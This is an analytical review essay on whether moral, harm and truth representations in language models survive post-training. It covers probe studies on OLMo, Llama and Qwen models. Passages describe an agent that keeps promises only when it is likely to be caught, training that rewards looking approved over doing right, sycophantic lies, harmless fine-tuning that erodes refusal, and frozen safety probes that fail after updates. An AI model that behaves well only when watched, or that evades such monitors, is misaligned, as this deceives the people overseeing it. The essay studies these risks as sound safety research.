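In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth describes what he would expect if his hypothesis were wrong. He attributes much of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky to this point, since he reads Yudkowsky as expecting AI to think in categories alien to ours, at least where it matters. If Wentworth adopts that premise, most hopes for a technical solution disappear. An AI couldn't faithfully follow instructions, because it would have no faithful internal representation of what the words mean. An AI that cared about keeping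 humans around would care about its own version of "humans", and might replace us with something that fitted that version and took fewer resources. Interpretability would find weak correlations that fail to generalise, and the harm directions in present models would presumably be among them. Wentworth finds a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable under that premise, but he puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at about 10–20%.

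He admits that the story is simplified. The more realistic worry is that a translation exists but would be very long in the system's own terms, so training would have to match it very precisely.

In the first comment under the post, the commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, expects a capable AI to share many of our concepts about the natural world, such as electrons, and fewer about what one can do with things. The largest differences should appear in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that holds them. "Easy to understand" is an example, since ease depends on who is trying to understand. An AI with no experience of effort might have seven categories for how well a problem yields to seven methods, and none that matches our word. The commenter says human values are heavily reflective.

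A sceptic in the same discussion replied that one can describe what an animal values without sharing those values, so values look like ordinary facts about a species. Another participant gave examples on the other side: people care a great deal about their own joy and pain, and about having some control over their futures, and both refer back to the person who cares. The two positions are compatible, because pain is a reflective concept for the person who feels it but an external fact for a system that predicts how that person will react. A system could learn the external fact very well from human writing and still form quite different concepts to describe itself. The comment therefore gives more reason to doubt that an AI would apply human moral concepts to its own conduct than to doubt that it would have them.

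### Representing a value and choosing by it

Another comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argues that because human behaviour depends on human values, an efficient model of anything closely tied to that behaviour should contain those values as fairly explicit variables. It may even contain the values people would reach after more reflection, just as knowing the correct answer helps a teacher predict students' mistakes. Someone objected that what people pursue differs from what they profess. The reply was that a good predictor would represent both, because professed values also shape what people do. But the same commenter sees little reason to expect these representations to relate to the AI's own values in a way we would like. An actor can play a murderer convincingly without wanting to kill anyone, and a murderer could also convincingly play a harmless person.

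A small example shows how hard the two can be to tell apart. An agent can gain 10 by breaking a promise to a client, and will lose 50 if the client finds out, which happens with probability $q$. If the agent also places a cost $c$ on the betrayal itself, the expected value of breaking the promise is

$$V = 10 - 50q - c$$

An agent with $c = 0$ keeps the promise when the chance of discovery, $q$, is 0.5, since $V$ is then −15, and breaks it when $q$ is 0.1, since $V$ is then 5. It needs a good concept of betrayal in both cases to foresee the client's anger, so a probe would read the concept equally well. The usual interventions would not expose the agent either. If a researcher erased the betrayal direction at $q = 0.5$, the agent would no longer expect any anger and would break its promise. This would look like proof that its moral concept had been guiding it, but the concept guided it only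 by helping it predict the penalty. An agent with $c = 20$ keeps the promise even when nobody could find out. To distinguish the two agents, researchers need to vary the chance of discovery while leaving the wrong itself unchanged.

Most of the theoretical case for persistence concerns only representation. The agent with $c = 0$ would satisfy the accounts of linear structure, the theorem about Alice and Bob, the measurements of convergence and the argument from predicting people. De Blanc's corridor concerns what an agent's values refer to after its model changes, and the agent certainly chooses by those values. Gao's argument concerns both reference and choice, because a slight error in what a concept refers to becomes serious only when an agent optimises for it. The previous section raised a worry about choice alone, that nobody knows how to make an AI pursue one chosen concept. The comment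 apparently by Yudkowsky expresses this worry, and Wentworth agrees that ordinary training won't do this reliably. One of his hopes is to find the part of a network that searches for plans and aim it directly at the right concept, which would require natural abstraction to be true and much better interpretability.

There is a theoretical reason to think that a network that already represents a value is easier to train to act on it. Training tends to reuse what a network already has, as the misalignment experiments in the previous section suggest, so it can easily tie behaviour to a compact concept of wrongness. But a network trained on human text also has a concept of what people will approve of, and training can use that just as easily. The two concepts agree on nearly all training examples. Where they disagree, the person assigning the reward has by definition approved of something wrong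 or disapproved of something right, so each of these examples pushes the network towards relying on the concept of approval. More training of this kind doesn't correct the error. Better supervision could correct it, if the people assigning rewards were rarely fooled. So could a large enough difference in simplicity, if the concept of wrongness were so much simpler for the network that a few contrary examples didn't matter.

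## Following moral directions from pretraining through post-training

If moral directions arise because they help a network predict text, they should form during pretraining. The easiest way to see what happens to them once training rewards something else is to follow one network through all its stages. Few developers release the intermediate versions this requires, but the research institute Ai2 does so for its OLMo models. In September 2026, Reblitz-Richardson tracked the moral subspace of OLMo-3-7B across 25 versions, from early pretraining to the finished chat model.

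### One model at 25 points in its training

The subspace has one direction for each of three datasets: Moral Stories, a collection of fables, and everyday first-person statements from a benchmark called ETHICS. Reblitz-Richardson read the directions at layer 16 of 32, averaging the residual stream over the words of each text. The directions are related but distinct. The fables direction has a cosine of 0.53 with a pooled moral direction, and the ETHICS direction has a cosine of 0.36.

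The table compares each stage with the subspace's form at the end of pretraining.

| Stage | Cosine with the form at the end of pretraining | Accuracy of a refit moral probe |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, step 1,000 | 0.869 | 100% |
| End of pretraining | 0.999 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.757 | 100% |
| Preference optimisation | 0.757 | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.757–0.759 | 100% |

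Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, turned the subspace by about 40 degrees. The subspace then barely moved during preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The arrangement of the directions inside it also stayed about the same. When each dataset's direction is scaled to length 1, its projection onto the plane of the other two has a length of 0.54 to 0.66 in the base model (the model after pretraining alone), 0.52 to 0.64 in the chat model, and 0.54 to 0.67 in OLMo-3-Think, a version trained to reason before answering. This fits the description of a single rigid rotation.

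The probe's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe that scores 100% after 1,000 steps cannot improve, and its score would fall only if the distinction weakened enough for the probe to mix up some of the texts. In a harder test, Reblitz-Richardson checked whether the moral direction merely picked up memorised wording, and it sorted only 67% of a set of Moral Stories texts correctly. A score like that could have risen or fallen during post-training.

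The rise from 0.869 to 0.999 is partly to be expected, because anything that changes gradually becomes more like its final form over time. The base model's direction separating harmful from harmless requests, a precursor of refusal, rose similarly, from 0.93 to 1.0 over 13 late checkpoints. The initial 0.869 is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that the moral direction would already be within 30 degrees of its final position after 1,000 steps. But a network at that stage has learned little beyond which words tend to occur together, so the direction may at first have reflected vocabulary more than moral content.

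A less saturated measurement, which could have come out otherwise, gives better evidence that moral content becomes readable early in pretraining. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (August 2026), Reblitz-Richardson fitted a separate probe for each of six moral foundations, the usual five plus liberty, using only 32 pairs of texts per probe. In OLMo-2 1B, a smaller model, average accuracy was 51% before pretraining, 73% after 1,000 steps, 87% after 2,000 and 97% after 5,000.

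The August study also reports differences that can be compared with the 40-degree turn. With the same model and texts, a foundation's direction computed by difference in means had a cosine of only 0.67 to 0.72 with the direction taken from a probe's weights. Changing the texts made a much larger difference. In OLMo-2 7B, directions from Reblitz-Richardson's own pairs and from a published set of moral vignettes had cosines between 0.07 and 0.21. Some of that gap must be noise, since there were only five vignettes per foundation. Even so, supervised fine-tuning seems to have moved OLMo-3's moral subspace less than a different choice of examples might have, and any result about "the moral direction" depends on the examples used to find it.

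The flat cosine after supervised fine-tuning is better evidence of stability. In a space this large, a random turn by an angle $\varphi$ multiplies the cosine by about $\cos\varphi$, so even a 10-degree turn would have lowered it from 0.757 to about 0.746, but no later stage fell below 0.757. A direction could in principle circle its starting point at a constant angle, but random turns are unlikely to produce that path. It is harder to explain why the later stages changed the direction so little, because each started from a model that supervised fine-tuning had already altered. The order of the stages may matter as much as what each one rewards, and results for reinforcement learning on other models provide more direct evidence on this.

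### Refusal has a different history

Reblitz-Richardson compared the precursor in the base model with the chat model's refusal direction and found a cosine of 0.155. Unrelated directions in these activations rarely exceed 0.070, so the base model has a weak precursor of refusal. The low value isn't due to noise, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agree almost perfectly. The precursor also wasn't moving towards the later refusal direction over the 13 late checkpoints, where the cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Most of the refusal direction seems to have formed during post-training.

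The paper compares this 0.155 with the moral subspace's 0.999, but the 0.999 is for two points within pretraining. The fair comparison is with 0.757, which covers the same change from base model to chat model. The token positions also differ. The refusal directions come from the end of the chat template, which probably has little meaning for a model without chat training, while the moral directions come from ordinary text. Still, this probably doesn't explain all of the large gap between 0.757 and 0.155.

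A new refusal direction could still draw on the old moral representation. The experiment that copied activations between matched requests tested this and found only a narrow connection in OLMo-3. In the first 23 pairs, copying the full activations shifted the model's internal refusal reading by 0.083. Copying only the moral subspace shifted it by 0.028, copying only the harm direction by 0.026, and copying three random directions by 0.0005. Nearly all of the moral subspace's effect on refusal comes through the harm direction. With that direction removed from the subspace, the remaining shift was 0.013, below the 0.024 that the experiment could reliably detect.

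This causal result comes only from OLMo-3, which is not an ideal test case because it refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a graded set. Llama-3.1-8B refused nine out of ten, and its refusals draw on moral content more broadly. In that model, copying the moral directions transferred 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, while copying harm alone transferred 59% of the effect on refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusal depended on more than harm, but 19 pairs were too few to show how much more. Base models that all represent moral content can apparently become chat models whose refusals depend on it to very different degrees.

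OLMo-3's later training stages also did little to connect the model's moral representations with its answers. On a set of moral scenarios, the agreement between an internal reading of the foundations and the model's stated judgments was 38% after supervised fine-tuning, 48% after preference optimisation and 50% in the finished model. The correlation rose only from −0.19 to 0.05. The copying experiment shows that moral directions influence judgment, so the low agreement may partly be due to a crude reading or crude scenarios. But the model's judgments evidently did not follow its moral representation closely, even though that representation was stable and readable.

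### Fourteen models and human labels

Yu and colleagues studied many more models, but at only two points each, before and after post-training. Their seven pairs of models come from the Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families and range from 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of five moral foundations, they started with published vignettes, had a language model write more until there were about 200, and had people check the results. They compared these with breaches of social convention only, which are a demanding control because they also involve someone breaking a rule.

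On the labelled Reddit posts, all 35 combinations of base model and foundation showed some separation from the control. The separation was clearest for authority, with a median AUROC of 0.61, and weakest for loyalty, with 0.56. Directions built from invented scenarios therefore correspond loosely to how people label real posts.

Even these figures are somewhat inflated by how the layers were chosen. For each combination, Yu and colleagues report the layer with the greatest separation, after excluding layers where the posts fell on the wrong side of the control. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the posts fell on the wrong side in a third of layers on average. They also chose the steering layer by how well the model responded to steering. The success rate of 68 out of 70 therefore shows that a suitable layer usually exists, but it doesn't show that the whole network works this way.

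Post-training had opposite effects in different families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the separation for care grew by 0.35 standard deviations, and in Mistral-7B the separation for sanctity grew by 0.25. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five foundations became harder to separate. Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed. Steering followed the same pattern:

| Model or family | Effect of post-training on how strongly steering shifts questionnaire answers |
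|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | About 20 times stronger |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 3.5 times stronger |
| Four Qwen models | 2 to 4 times weaker |

So a good deal of OLMo-3's stability may come from how Ai2 trained it. However, the two studies measure different things. Yu and colleagues computed new directions for every model, which tests whether the foundations remain readable and can still affect behaviour. A model whose directions had all turned by 40 degrees could therefore look unchanged on their measures.

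Larger models did not reliably have cleaner representations. Llama-3.1-70B was more stable than the 8-billion-parameter version, but among the Qwen2.5 models the smallest was the cleanest, and in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions the directions often pointed the wrong way in the middle layers. These models cover only a small range of sizes by current standards, but the results count against the assumption that a more capable model will represent morality more cleanly.

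Steering the models towards loyalty, authority and sanctity also made them describe their politics as more conservative, as research on people would predict. This effect on other questions is the best sign that these directions capture something real about human morality. It is also what we would expect from a network that learned morality by predicting what people write.

### How many dimensions does morality take?

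Anyone who wants to know whether moral structure survives training needs some idea of what the structure is, and on this the studies disagree.

| Study | Directions measured | Result | Highest result possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reblitz-Richardson, OLMo-3 | 3, one per dataset | 3 dimensions | 3 |
| Reblitz-Richardson, OLMo-2 | 6, one per foundation | 5 dimensions | 5 |
| Yu and colleagues | 5, one per foundation | 5 separable foundations | 5 |

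All three results equal the maximum possible, so they mostly reflect how many categories the researcher started with. In the OLMo-2 study, the calculation first subtracts the average of the six directions, which leaves at most five dimensions. Six random directions and probes fitted to the untrained network also scored five.

In OLMo-2 1B, the six foundation directions have an average pairwise cosine of 0.26. Six directions for non-moral concepts such as tense, topic and formality, built the same way, average 0.013. The foundation directions therefore share a component that the non-moral directions don't. That component may reflect emotion rather than anything specifically moral, since texts about cruelty and betrayal are also emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson did not test a matching set of emotional but non-moral concepts.

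Yu and colleagues conclude instead that models divide morality into "multiple, irreducible geometric dimensions", but their own comparisons between moral foundations fit this poorly. Loyalty and authority nearly coincide in all 14 models, at most 0.27 standard deviations apart, and fairness lies closer to authority than to care in 12 of them. The five foundations look more like three groups: care, sanctity, and one containing loyalty, authority and fairness.

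Neither study found the grouping that the psychological theory predicts, with individualising foundations such as care and fairness on one side and binding ones such as loyalty, authority and sanctity on the other. Reblitz-Richardson's test could hardly have confirmed it, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two equal groups, so even a perfect match would arise by chance one time in ten. The distances that Yu and colleagues measured are stronger evidence against the grouping, at least in language models. The two studies also differ in the groupings they found. In OLMo-2 1B, care and sanctity fall into the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers, while sanctity stands apart from all the other foundations in 12 of the 14 other models. This may be because Reblitz-Richardson contrasted each foundation with neutral text, while Yu and colleagues contrasted the foundations with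 one another.

The foundations may not be the most natural units for the models. When Reblitz-Richardson used an algorithm to group OLMo-2 7B's activations on moral texts without labels, the groups bore almost no relation to the foundations (0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). For dilemmas that set one foundation against another, the two foundations' directions accounted on average for about 12% of the dilemma's direction. So even before post-training, the simple directions capture only a small part of how a model represents a hard moral choice.

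### Truth survives better than refusal

Truth is a useful comparison because there are more direct tests of whether its direction survives post-training. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, fitted truth probes to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied them unchanged to two post-trained versions. On six sets of factual statements, the base-model probes were at worst 2.3 percentage points less accurate than probes fitted to the post-trained model itself, and sometimes more accurate. Steering with the base model's truth direction also worked about as well as steering with the post-trained model's own. This evidence is stronger than the OLMo-3 evidence about morality because it tests whether the old direction still works for detecting truth and steering the model, not only how far it has rotated.

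The base model's refusal direction did not transfer in the same way. Adding Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own refusal direction made it refuse all 100 harmless test requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse 8. Adding the base model's direction to a version whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, on different data, produced 85 refusals. Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions transfer poorly from base models, but by this measure, how well they transfer depends heavily on the kind of post-training.

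In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared training methods by making three versions of each of three base models, one by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, one by fine-tuning on written reasoning about whether a request is safe, and one by a form of preference optimisation. Every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other methods, and in all three models the reasoning-trained version's direction differed most from the others. The preference method used partly different prompts, so the training method may not be the only cause of the differences, and the comparison leaves out reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. But it does show that preference optimisation can move a direction when it starts from a base model. This slightly supports the suspicion that OLMo-3's moral subspace stayed stable in the later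 training stages partly because of their place in the sequence.

The truth direction also survives post-training only partly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.62 in the chat version. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the figure fell from 0.74 to 0.59. A probe trained on every kind of example still worked well in the chat model, so the information about sycophantic lies was still there, but further from the direction for ordinary falsehood.

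Ying and colleagues also found that a plain cosine is a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer. Across pairs of datasets, it explained 56% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one worked on the other. A version weighted by how much the activations vary in each direction explained 98%:

$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma\, u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma\, v}}$$

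Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose activations vary along two independent axes with standard deviations of 3 and 0.1, and a direction turns from the first axis towards the second until the plain cosine is 0.757. The weighted cosine is still almost exactly 1, because activations barely vary along the second axis. If the direction instead starts on the second axis and turns towards the first until the plain cosine is 0.757, the weighted cosine is 0.04. OLMo-3's 40-degree turn could therefore have left an old moral probe working perfectly or made it useless, and the only way to find out is to apply the old probe to the new model.

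A direction that works across many domains also may not be one the model relies on. Ying and colleagues found that steering along the most general truth direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them. A general moral direction could likewise be easy to find and stable through training but have little effect on the model's behavior.

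Post-training rewards answers that people approve of, and sycophantic lies, which please the user, moved away from other falsehoods. If moral representations behave similarly, the kinds of wrongdoing that training happens to reward could move away from the general direction for wrongdoing, while stories about fallen cyclists stay where they were. The OLMo-3 measurements would miss this because the moral texts describe other people's conduct, from which the model gains nothing. To detect it, researchers would need examples in which the model itself benefits from doing something wrong, and would need to run the same probes on them before and after post-training.

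## Supervised fine-tuning tested with frozen probes

Companies often fine-tune chat models on their own data, and this can weaken a model's refusals even when the data are harmless. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 ordinary instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset, it starts planning the robbery, but it still refuses if it is instead trained for the same amount on school math problems.

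A model that helps plan a heist after fine-tuning may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may distinguish them as well as before but refuse less often. The refusal rate alone can't show which has happened. In November 2026, Cao and colleagues separated the two possibilities by fitting harm probes on eight chat models and applying them, unchanged, to 138 fine-tuned versions.

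### Design of the experiment

The eight models come from five families (Llama, Qwen, Ministral, Gemma and OLMo) and have 8 to 32 billion parameters. Cao and colleagues trained each one on five harmless datasets, three times per dataset with different random seeds. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain general or coding instructions, while GSM8K contains mathematics problems and MedQA medical exam questions. These 120 runs used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In 18 further runs, Cao and colleagues retrained all the weights of two models. Every run lasted 200 steps, with eight examples per step.

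A frozen probe is a stricter test than a refit one, because the concept has to stay readable in the way the original model encoded it. A company that built a monitor for one model and kept using it after an update would be relying on a frozen probe.

An AUROC close to 1 leaves little room to see improvement or slight damage. Cao and colleagues therefore also measured how far apart the probe's scores for the two classes are, relative to their spread, and compared this separation with the original model's:

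$$d' = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{s}_{\text{harmless}}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}$$

They read the activations at the last token of the request and at the last template token, where the model computes the first word of its answer. As Zhao and colleagues had found, activations at the first position cluster by whether the request is harmful, and those at the second cluster by whether the model will refuse. Researchers who read only the second position could mistake a weaker tendency to refuse for a weaker representation of harm.

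Cao and colleagues count refusal as weakened when the share of harmful requests a model answers rises by at least 10 percentage points. This happened in 84 of the 138 fine-tuned models. Training on Alpaca weakened refusal in every run, training on the mathematics problems did so only in OLMo-2-13B, and training on the medical questions never did.

### Harm stays readable at the end of the request

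At the last token of the request, the frozen probes separated harmful from harmless requests in every fine-tuned model, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. AUROC was at least 0.9987, and retention was between 0.97 and 1.13. With their original thresholds, the probes still classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly. Retention was essentially unrelated to how much compliance had risen (a rank correlation of 0.16).

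In models with weakened refusal, fine-tuning moved the activations for a typical request by about half the distance between the original harmful and harmless averages, and in one model by 1.5 times that distance. In the earlier two-number example, a harmful request that goes from (2, 0) to (2, 3) has moved that far, but a probe that measures only the first number still gives 2.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured the turning directly, after much longer training. He fitted harm probes on four base models and applied them to each one's chat version and to a reasoning version that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples, mostly written by a stronger model. The direction between harmless and harmful requests turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. If each class were spread equally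 in all directions and turning were the only source of loss, a frozen probe would keep a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation available to a refit one. For the reasoning models, that share would be 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the turn therefore seems to have been in directions that don't affect the probes' scores. Directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", turned by similar amounts.

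Frozen probes don't always keep working after further training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports probes that fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. A linear map with an offset, fitted between the old and new activations without any labels, restored them, so the information was still present in a form the old probes could not detect. Because frozen probes can fail in this way, Cao and colleagues' result is a real finding about this kind of fine-tuning, but 200 steps may be too few to show the drift that longer training can cause.

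It is also somewhat unclear what survived fine-tuning, because the harmful requests came from two safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from collections of everyday instructions, so a probe could score well by recognising the style of a benchmark rather than harmfulness. The table gives median retention for the main probe and for several checks.

| Readout | End of request: refusal weakened | End of request: refusal held | Before answer: refusal weakened | Before answer: refusal held |
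|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen harm probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Refit harm probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen probe, safe and unsafe prompts with the same alarming words | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Frozen probe, requests from new sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for the length of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Harmless and harmful prompts that share alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?") are the better test, and the probes kept nearly all their separation on them. On requests from new sources, the probes lost about a sixth of their separation where refusal had weakened. Tsatsos also compared his probes with a classifier that saw only the text. On prompts with shared alarming words, the text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.73 and the probes reached 0.88 to 0.93. On a second set, the probes'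 lead shrank to as little as 0.03, and they flagged 29% to 42% of requests that only sounded dangerous. So some of what persists in these experiments is probably a representation of how dangerous a request sounds.

### The change appears just before the answer

At the last template token, median retention was 0.38 in models with weakened refusal and 0.87 in the others. The original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests there, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. Scores for harmless requests stayed about the same, while scores for harmful requests moved towards them by widely varying amounts. The gap between the two average scores shrank to about half its original size and the spread of scores grew by 30%, which together explain most of the fall in retention. The probe still ranked the requests well, with an AUROC of at least 0.981, so a new threshold would still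 separate the classes.

Models whose compliance had risen more retained less separation, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across all 138 models. But the same rise in compliance doesn't correspond to the same retained separation in every model. Five versions of Gemma-3-12B retained only 0.42 to 0.50 although their compliance had risen by at most 8 points, while Qwen3-32B retained at least 0.57 after rises of 11 to 20 points.

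The pattern also holds for individual requests. Cao and colleagues placed each one on a scale from 0, the original model's average for harmless requests, to 1, its average for harmful ones. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on Alpaca, a request for tools to scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model answered it. A request about stealing personal information stayed at about 0.98, and the model refused. A request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still declined, giving a warning instead of its stock refusal. Across models, the requests that got through had a median position of 0.95 at the end of the request and 0.39 just before the answer. Most of them had not been borderline for the original model.

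Any fine-tuning on answers is likely to change the representation at the token where answers begin, and the length probe confirms this. *Represented but misread* (2026) found the same for authorship. Probes transferred from base to post-trained models with little loss on the text itself, but post-training reorganised the information at the position where the answer forms. The harm readout followed refusal much more closely than the length readout did. In all eight models, every version with weakened refusal retained less of the harm readout than every version whose refusals held, while the length readout showed this pattern in only two.

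In runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention had already fallen to 0.50 after 200 training examples, when compliance had made less than half of its eventual rise. One would expect this order if the internal change caused the change in behaviour, but Cao and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations and make no causal claim.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Other experiments suggest why the two can come apart so easily. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with their chat versions. They scored how strongly an internal state $h$ favours refusal by comparing the scores $z$ it gives to words that begin refusals, $R$, with those for words that begin compliant answers, $C$:

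$$\text{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(h)}$$

The change in this score across a component measures how much refusal that component adds. Harm was already readable in the base models, most clearly in what attention adds in the early layers, and post-training did not make it systematically more readable. But in all 18 pairs, post-training increased how much refusal the MLP components add for harmful requests. The median share of that contribution from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%. Developers therefore seem to add refusal mostly late in a network that already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. In six reasoning models, harm stayed readable throughout the written reasoning, but the MLPs added little refusal until the answer began.

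A late step of this kind should be easy to break and repair, and Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found both in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training until it answered none of the harmful test requests unsafely. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it answered up to 86% of the test requests unsafely. Ten safety examples then brought the rate back to zero. Ten examples are far too few to teach a network what harm is, so the repaired model must have still been able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, unless it had learned to refuse nearly everything. Its scores on knowledge tests stayed about the same after a similar repair, but those tests wouldn't show whether it refused harmless requests.

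Guo and colleagues attribute the damage to the final layer, because copying the safe model's final-layer state into the damaged model restored 96.9% of its preference for refusal words. This result is weaker evidence than it appears, since the final-layer state almost completely determines the next word, and copying it would restore refusal no matter which layers were damaged. Cao and colleagues found that models with weakened and intact refusal start to differ between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, which suggests that the change begins well before the final layer.

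In terms of the four senses of persistence, harm stayed readable, including along the original direction. Its connection to behaviour weakened, because requests with the same readout as before now got a different answer. The model may never have relied on the particular direction used by the probes, since refusal could have depended on another representation of harm that normally varies with it. The loss on requests from new sources is the only hint about reference, and it might mean that the fine-tuned models group unfamiliar harmful requests a little differently.

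### Drift of the refusal direction

An earlier result seems to conflict with this stability. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on a mixture of reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue. At each checkpoint they recomputed the refusal direction and compared it with the original by cosine similarity. The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply during the first pass through the data. The drift was always strong in the layers near the output. In Llama-2, the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers rose from 6% to 61%.

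To test whether the drift contributes to the loss of refusal, they added a penalty for changing how far the training examples' activations lie along the original refusal direction $r$:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum \left| r \cdot h_{\text{now}} - r \cdot h_{\text{start}} \right|$$

In Llama-2, a mild penalty throughout training cut the success rate to 29%, and a strong penalty early in training cut it to 20%, with no loss on the reasoning task. In Llama-3, the mild penalty reduced the rate only from 71% to 63%. These results are causal evidence that movement along the refusal direction matters, but the penalty restrains all such movement, so they can't isolate the effect of the direction itself turning. Drift can also occur after brief training. After Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just ten harmful examples, harmful requests activated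 the original refusal directions less, and the recomputed directions had moved away from the originals.

The findings are compatible because the refusal direction comes from the end of the template, where Cao and colleagues also found large changes. They tested both standard directions and found that, where refusal had weakened, the original refusal direction, read just before the answer, kept a median of 0.43 of its separation. The original harm direction, read at the end of the request, kept 1.01. The difference in methods also matters, because a recomputed direction can turn a lot, as it did in Tsatsos's models, while the old one still works.

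Training length is a more serious difference. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* used about 100 times as many training examples, counting repeats, and did not measure harm at the end of the request. Tsatsos's reasoning models had even more training and still kept most of the harm readout, so the stability is less likely to be only a result of short training runs.

### Why this fine-tuning may be an easy test

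Cao and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. They repeated the LoRA runs on one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Retention at the end of the request was 1.01 to 1.04 in all 15 versions. Just before the reasoning begins, it fell to between 0.60 and 0.70 after training on the general and coding instructions. After that training, the model almost stopped reasoning before it answered, so its behaviour is hard to compare. The test also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, since DeepSeek made this model by supervised training on reasoning examples.

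None of the datasets favoured models that stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests, which looks like a harder test, and the harm representation barely changed. But a model has to understand a request for help with a robbery to help with it, so even this training doesn't favour losing the distinction. Reinforcement learning changes what the model is rewarded for. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with a reward for coding and found that a frozen probe for a non-moral concept lost about twice as much performance as a refit one.

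## Reinforcement learning for reasoning and for agentic tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on problems that a program can score, such as mathematics with known answers and code with tests. Researchers call training on such problems reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

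### Why RLVR might disturb concepts less than supervised tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers that somebody else wrote, whereas RLVR trains it on its own. In the usual algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model answers each problem several times. If $R_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that problem, the answer's advantage is

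$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning differ most in how they treat unlikely words. When training makes a token more likely, the push on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave it. Suppose a textbook solution contains a phrase whose first token the model gave a probability of 0.01. Supervised tuning pushes on that token with a strength of 0.99 every time the phrase occurs. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, where it would begin the phrase only once in a hundred attempts. Most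 tokens in those answers are ones it already expected, so the push on them is small. Supervised tuning therefore has to change the model's style along with its answers, and each of these changes might disturb something unrelated.

Many RLVR runs also include a penalty for leaving the starting model:

$$\text{objective} = \text{reward term} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{now}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

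The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two models' predictions are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to predictions, not activations, so rotating a network's internal directions and the weights that read them to match would not change the penalty.

Both protections could weaken in a much longer training run. The model trains on its own current outputs, so many small steps can take it far from where it began. The penalty discourages moving far from the starting model, but a developer who wants large gains in skill has a reason to reduce it.

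### Mathematics and code

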